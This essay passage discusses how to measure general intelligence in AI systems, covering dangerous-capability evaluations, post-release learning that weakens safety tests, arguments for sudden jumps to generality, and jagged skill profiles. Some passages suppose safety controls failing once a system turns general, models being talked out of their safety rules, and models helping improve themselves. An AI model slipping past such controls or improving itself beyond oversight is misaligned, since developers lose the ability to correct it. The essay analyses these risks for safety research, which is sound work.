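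The AGI Society checked Astra against a much longer list of proposed tests and concluded that none is generally accepted. Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for, fits the coverage view. The robot student test, in which a machine takes university courses alongside people and must earn a degree, fits the learning view better. For some of the tests, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

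The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. A company's models together may cover far more skills than any one of them. That is enough for a customer who can use them all, but it doesn't show that Astra is generally intelligent.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

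AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. These tests check a list of skills, and they can work. OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and let only trusted testers use the strongest abilities.

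On the coverage view, the main danger is an incomplete list of skills to test. A model that can't do something on the day of the test won't be able to do it a month later unless somebody retrains it, and the developer can then test it again. On the emergence view, retraining on harmless subjects might also produce a dangerous skill, so repeating only the tests related to the new training isn't enough.

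If a system can learn after its release, a safety test is a weaker guide to what it will be able to do later. Suppose two systems each complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks. After 20 practice attempts with feedback, one completes 6% and the other 40%. A single test before the practice would make them look equally safe. Testers could let a system practise in a closed environment and record how fast it improves. They would also need to test it with its notes and tools, since other copies can learn from one copy's notes.

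How urgent this is depends on how well systems learn while in use. The agents that Asawa and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026 gained only about a quarter of what they could have gained from experience, and people can read and delete an agent's notes. Both facts are reassuring, but better continual learning would make them less so.

### Whether generality comes all at once

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. His main analogy is universal computation. Given enough time and memory, a machine that meets a few simple conditions can run any program, while one that just misses them can't. He argues that people can similarly form a useful mental model of anything by treating many parts as one thing, as when they think of a crowd of traders as "the market". In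 his view, a mind acting in a world much larger than itself needs this ability because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

Ruthenis thinks language models only look general. If we tell a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, though it has probably never seen that variable. He thinks the model does this by filling in a blank in an arithmetic procedure it already has. Larger procedures, such as one for mathematical reasoning in general, would have larger blanks. On his account, models have a vast number of these procedures but can't create new ones.

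Safety methods that control a system without general intelligence might fail once the system developed it, and developers would have little time to correct them. Ruthenis allows that a newly general system might be weak at first, because its general reasoning might have few resources or rarely control its behaviour. But he thinks its behaviour would then resemble that of earlier systems, so developers could miss the change or learn the wrong lessons from it.

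The analogy with universal computers supports a sharp definition of general intelligence better than it supports a sudden change in ability. A universal computer can be too slow to be useful, and its speed can increase gradually. In a very small experiment by Raventós and colleagues, models likewise began to improve on new tasks before they switched from memorising to a general method. The year's games and proofs also make it harder to say that models can only fill in blanks. If filling in blanks can produce a new proof of a famous conjecture, it is unclear what a model without general intelligence should be unable to do.

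Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also expects a sudden change, but from a different kind of AI. He doubts that language models will lead to machines far more capable than people. He expects those to come from a more brain-like method that can work things out without human text to imitate. He guesses that once such a method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. Ten researchers could do 30 person-years of work in three years.

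The usual reply is that measured ability has risen gradually. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time for this length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress sped up without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The Remote Labor Index shows a similar pattern in 2026.

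This is fairly good evidence about language models, but it barely counts against Byrnes's argument, since he predicts the jump for a method that doesn't exist yet. Ruthenis can also accept a gradual rise before general intelligence appears, and even for a while afterwards, so his claim is hard to refute with test scores. To test it, developers would have to look inside a model for a change in how it solves problems.

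### Profiles of strengths and weaknesses

If ability rises by degrees but unevenly, a single score can hide the changes that matter most for safety. In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to people. Two models with the same average score could need quite different precautions if one is very persuasive but often wrong, and the other is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules.

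Uneven skills can make a model more or less dangerous. A model that is brilliant at programming but has no common sense could cause an accident by pursuing a narrow goal too literally. But a model with serious gaps depends on people to fill them, so it is less likely to carry out a long plan alone. Morris and colleagues suggest watching the lowest scores as well as the highest, because an attack usually requires several skills. A model that had been excellent at chemistry for years might become dangerous only when it also became good at planning.

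They predict something similar about jobs. Very uneven models may mostly help workers, who can concentrate on what the models do badly. A model with few gaps might have little effect until it became cheaper than a person, and then replace people quickly.

Profiles could also give some warning of the sudden changes that Ruthenis and Byrnes expect. Morris and colleagues, who give their own opinions and not Google DeepMind's policy, say that strong scores in programming and AI research could be a sign that models will soon help improve themselves. An unusually high score for learning new abilities could be a similar sign. They concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Its profile would then soon be out of date, except perhaps for its score for how fast it learns.
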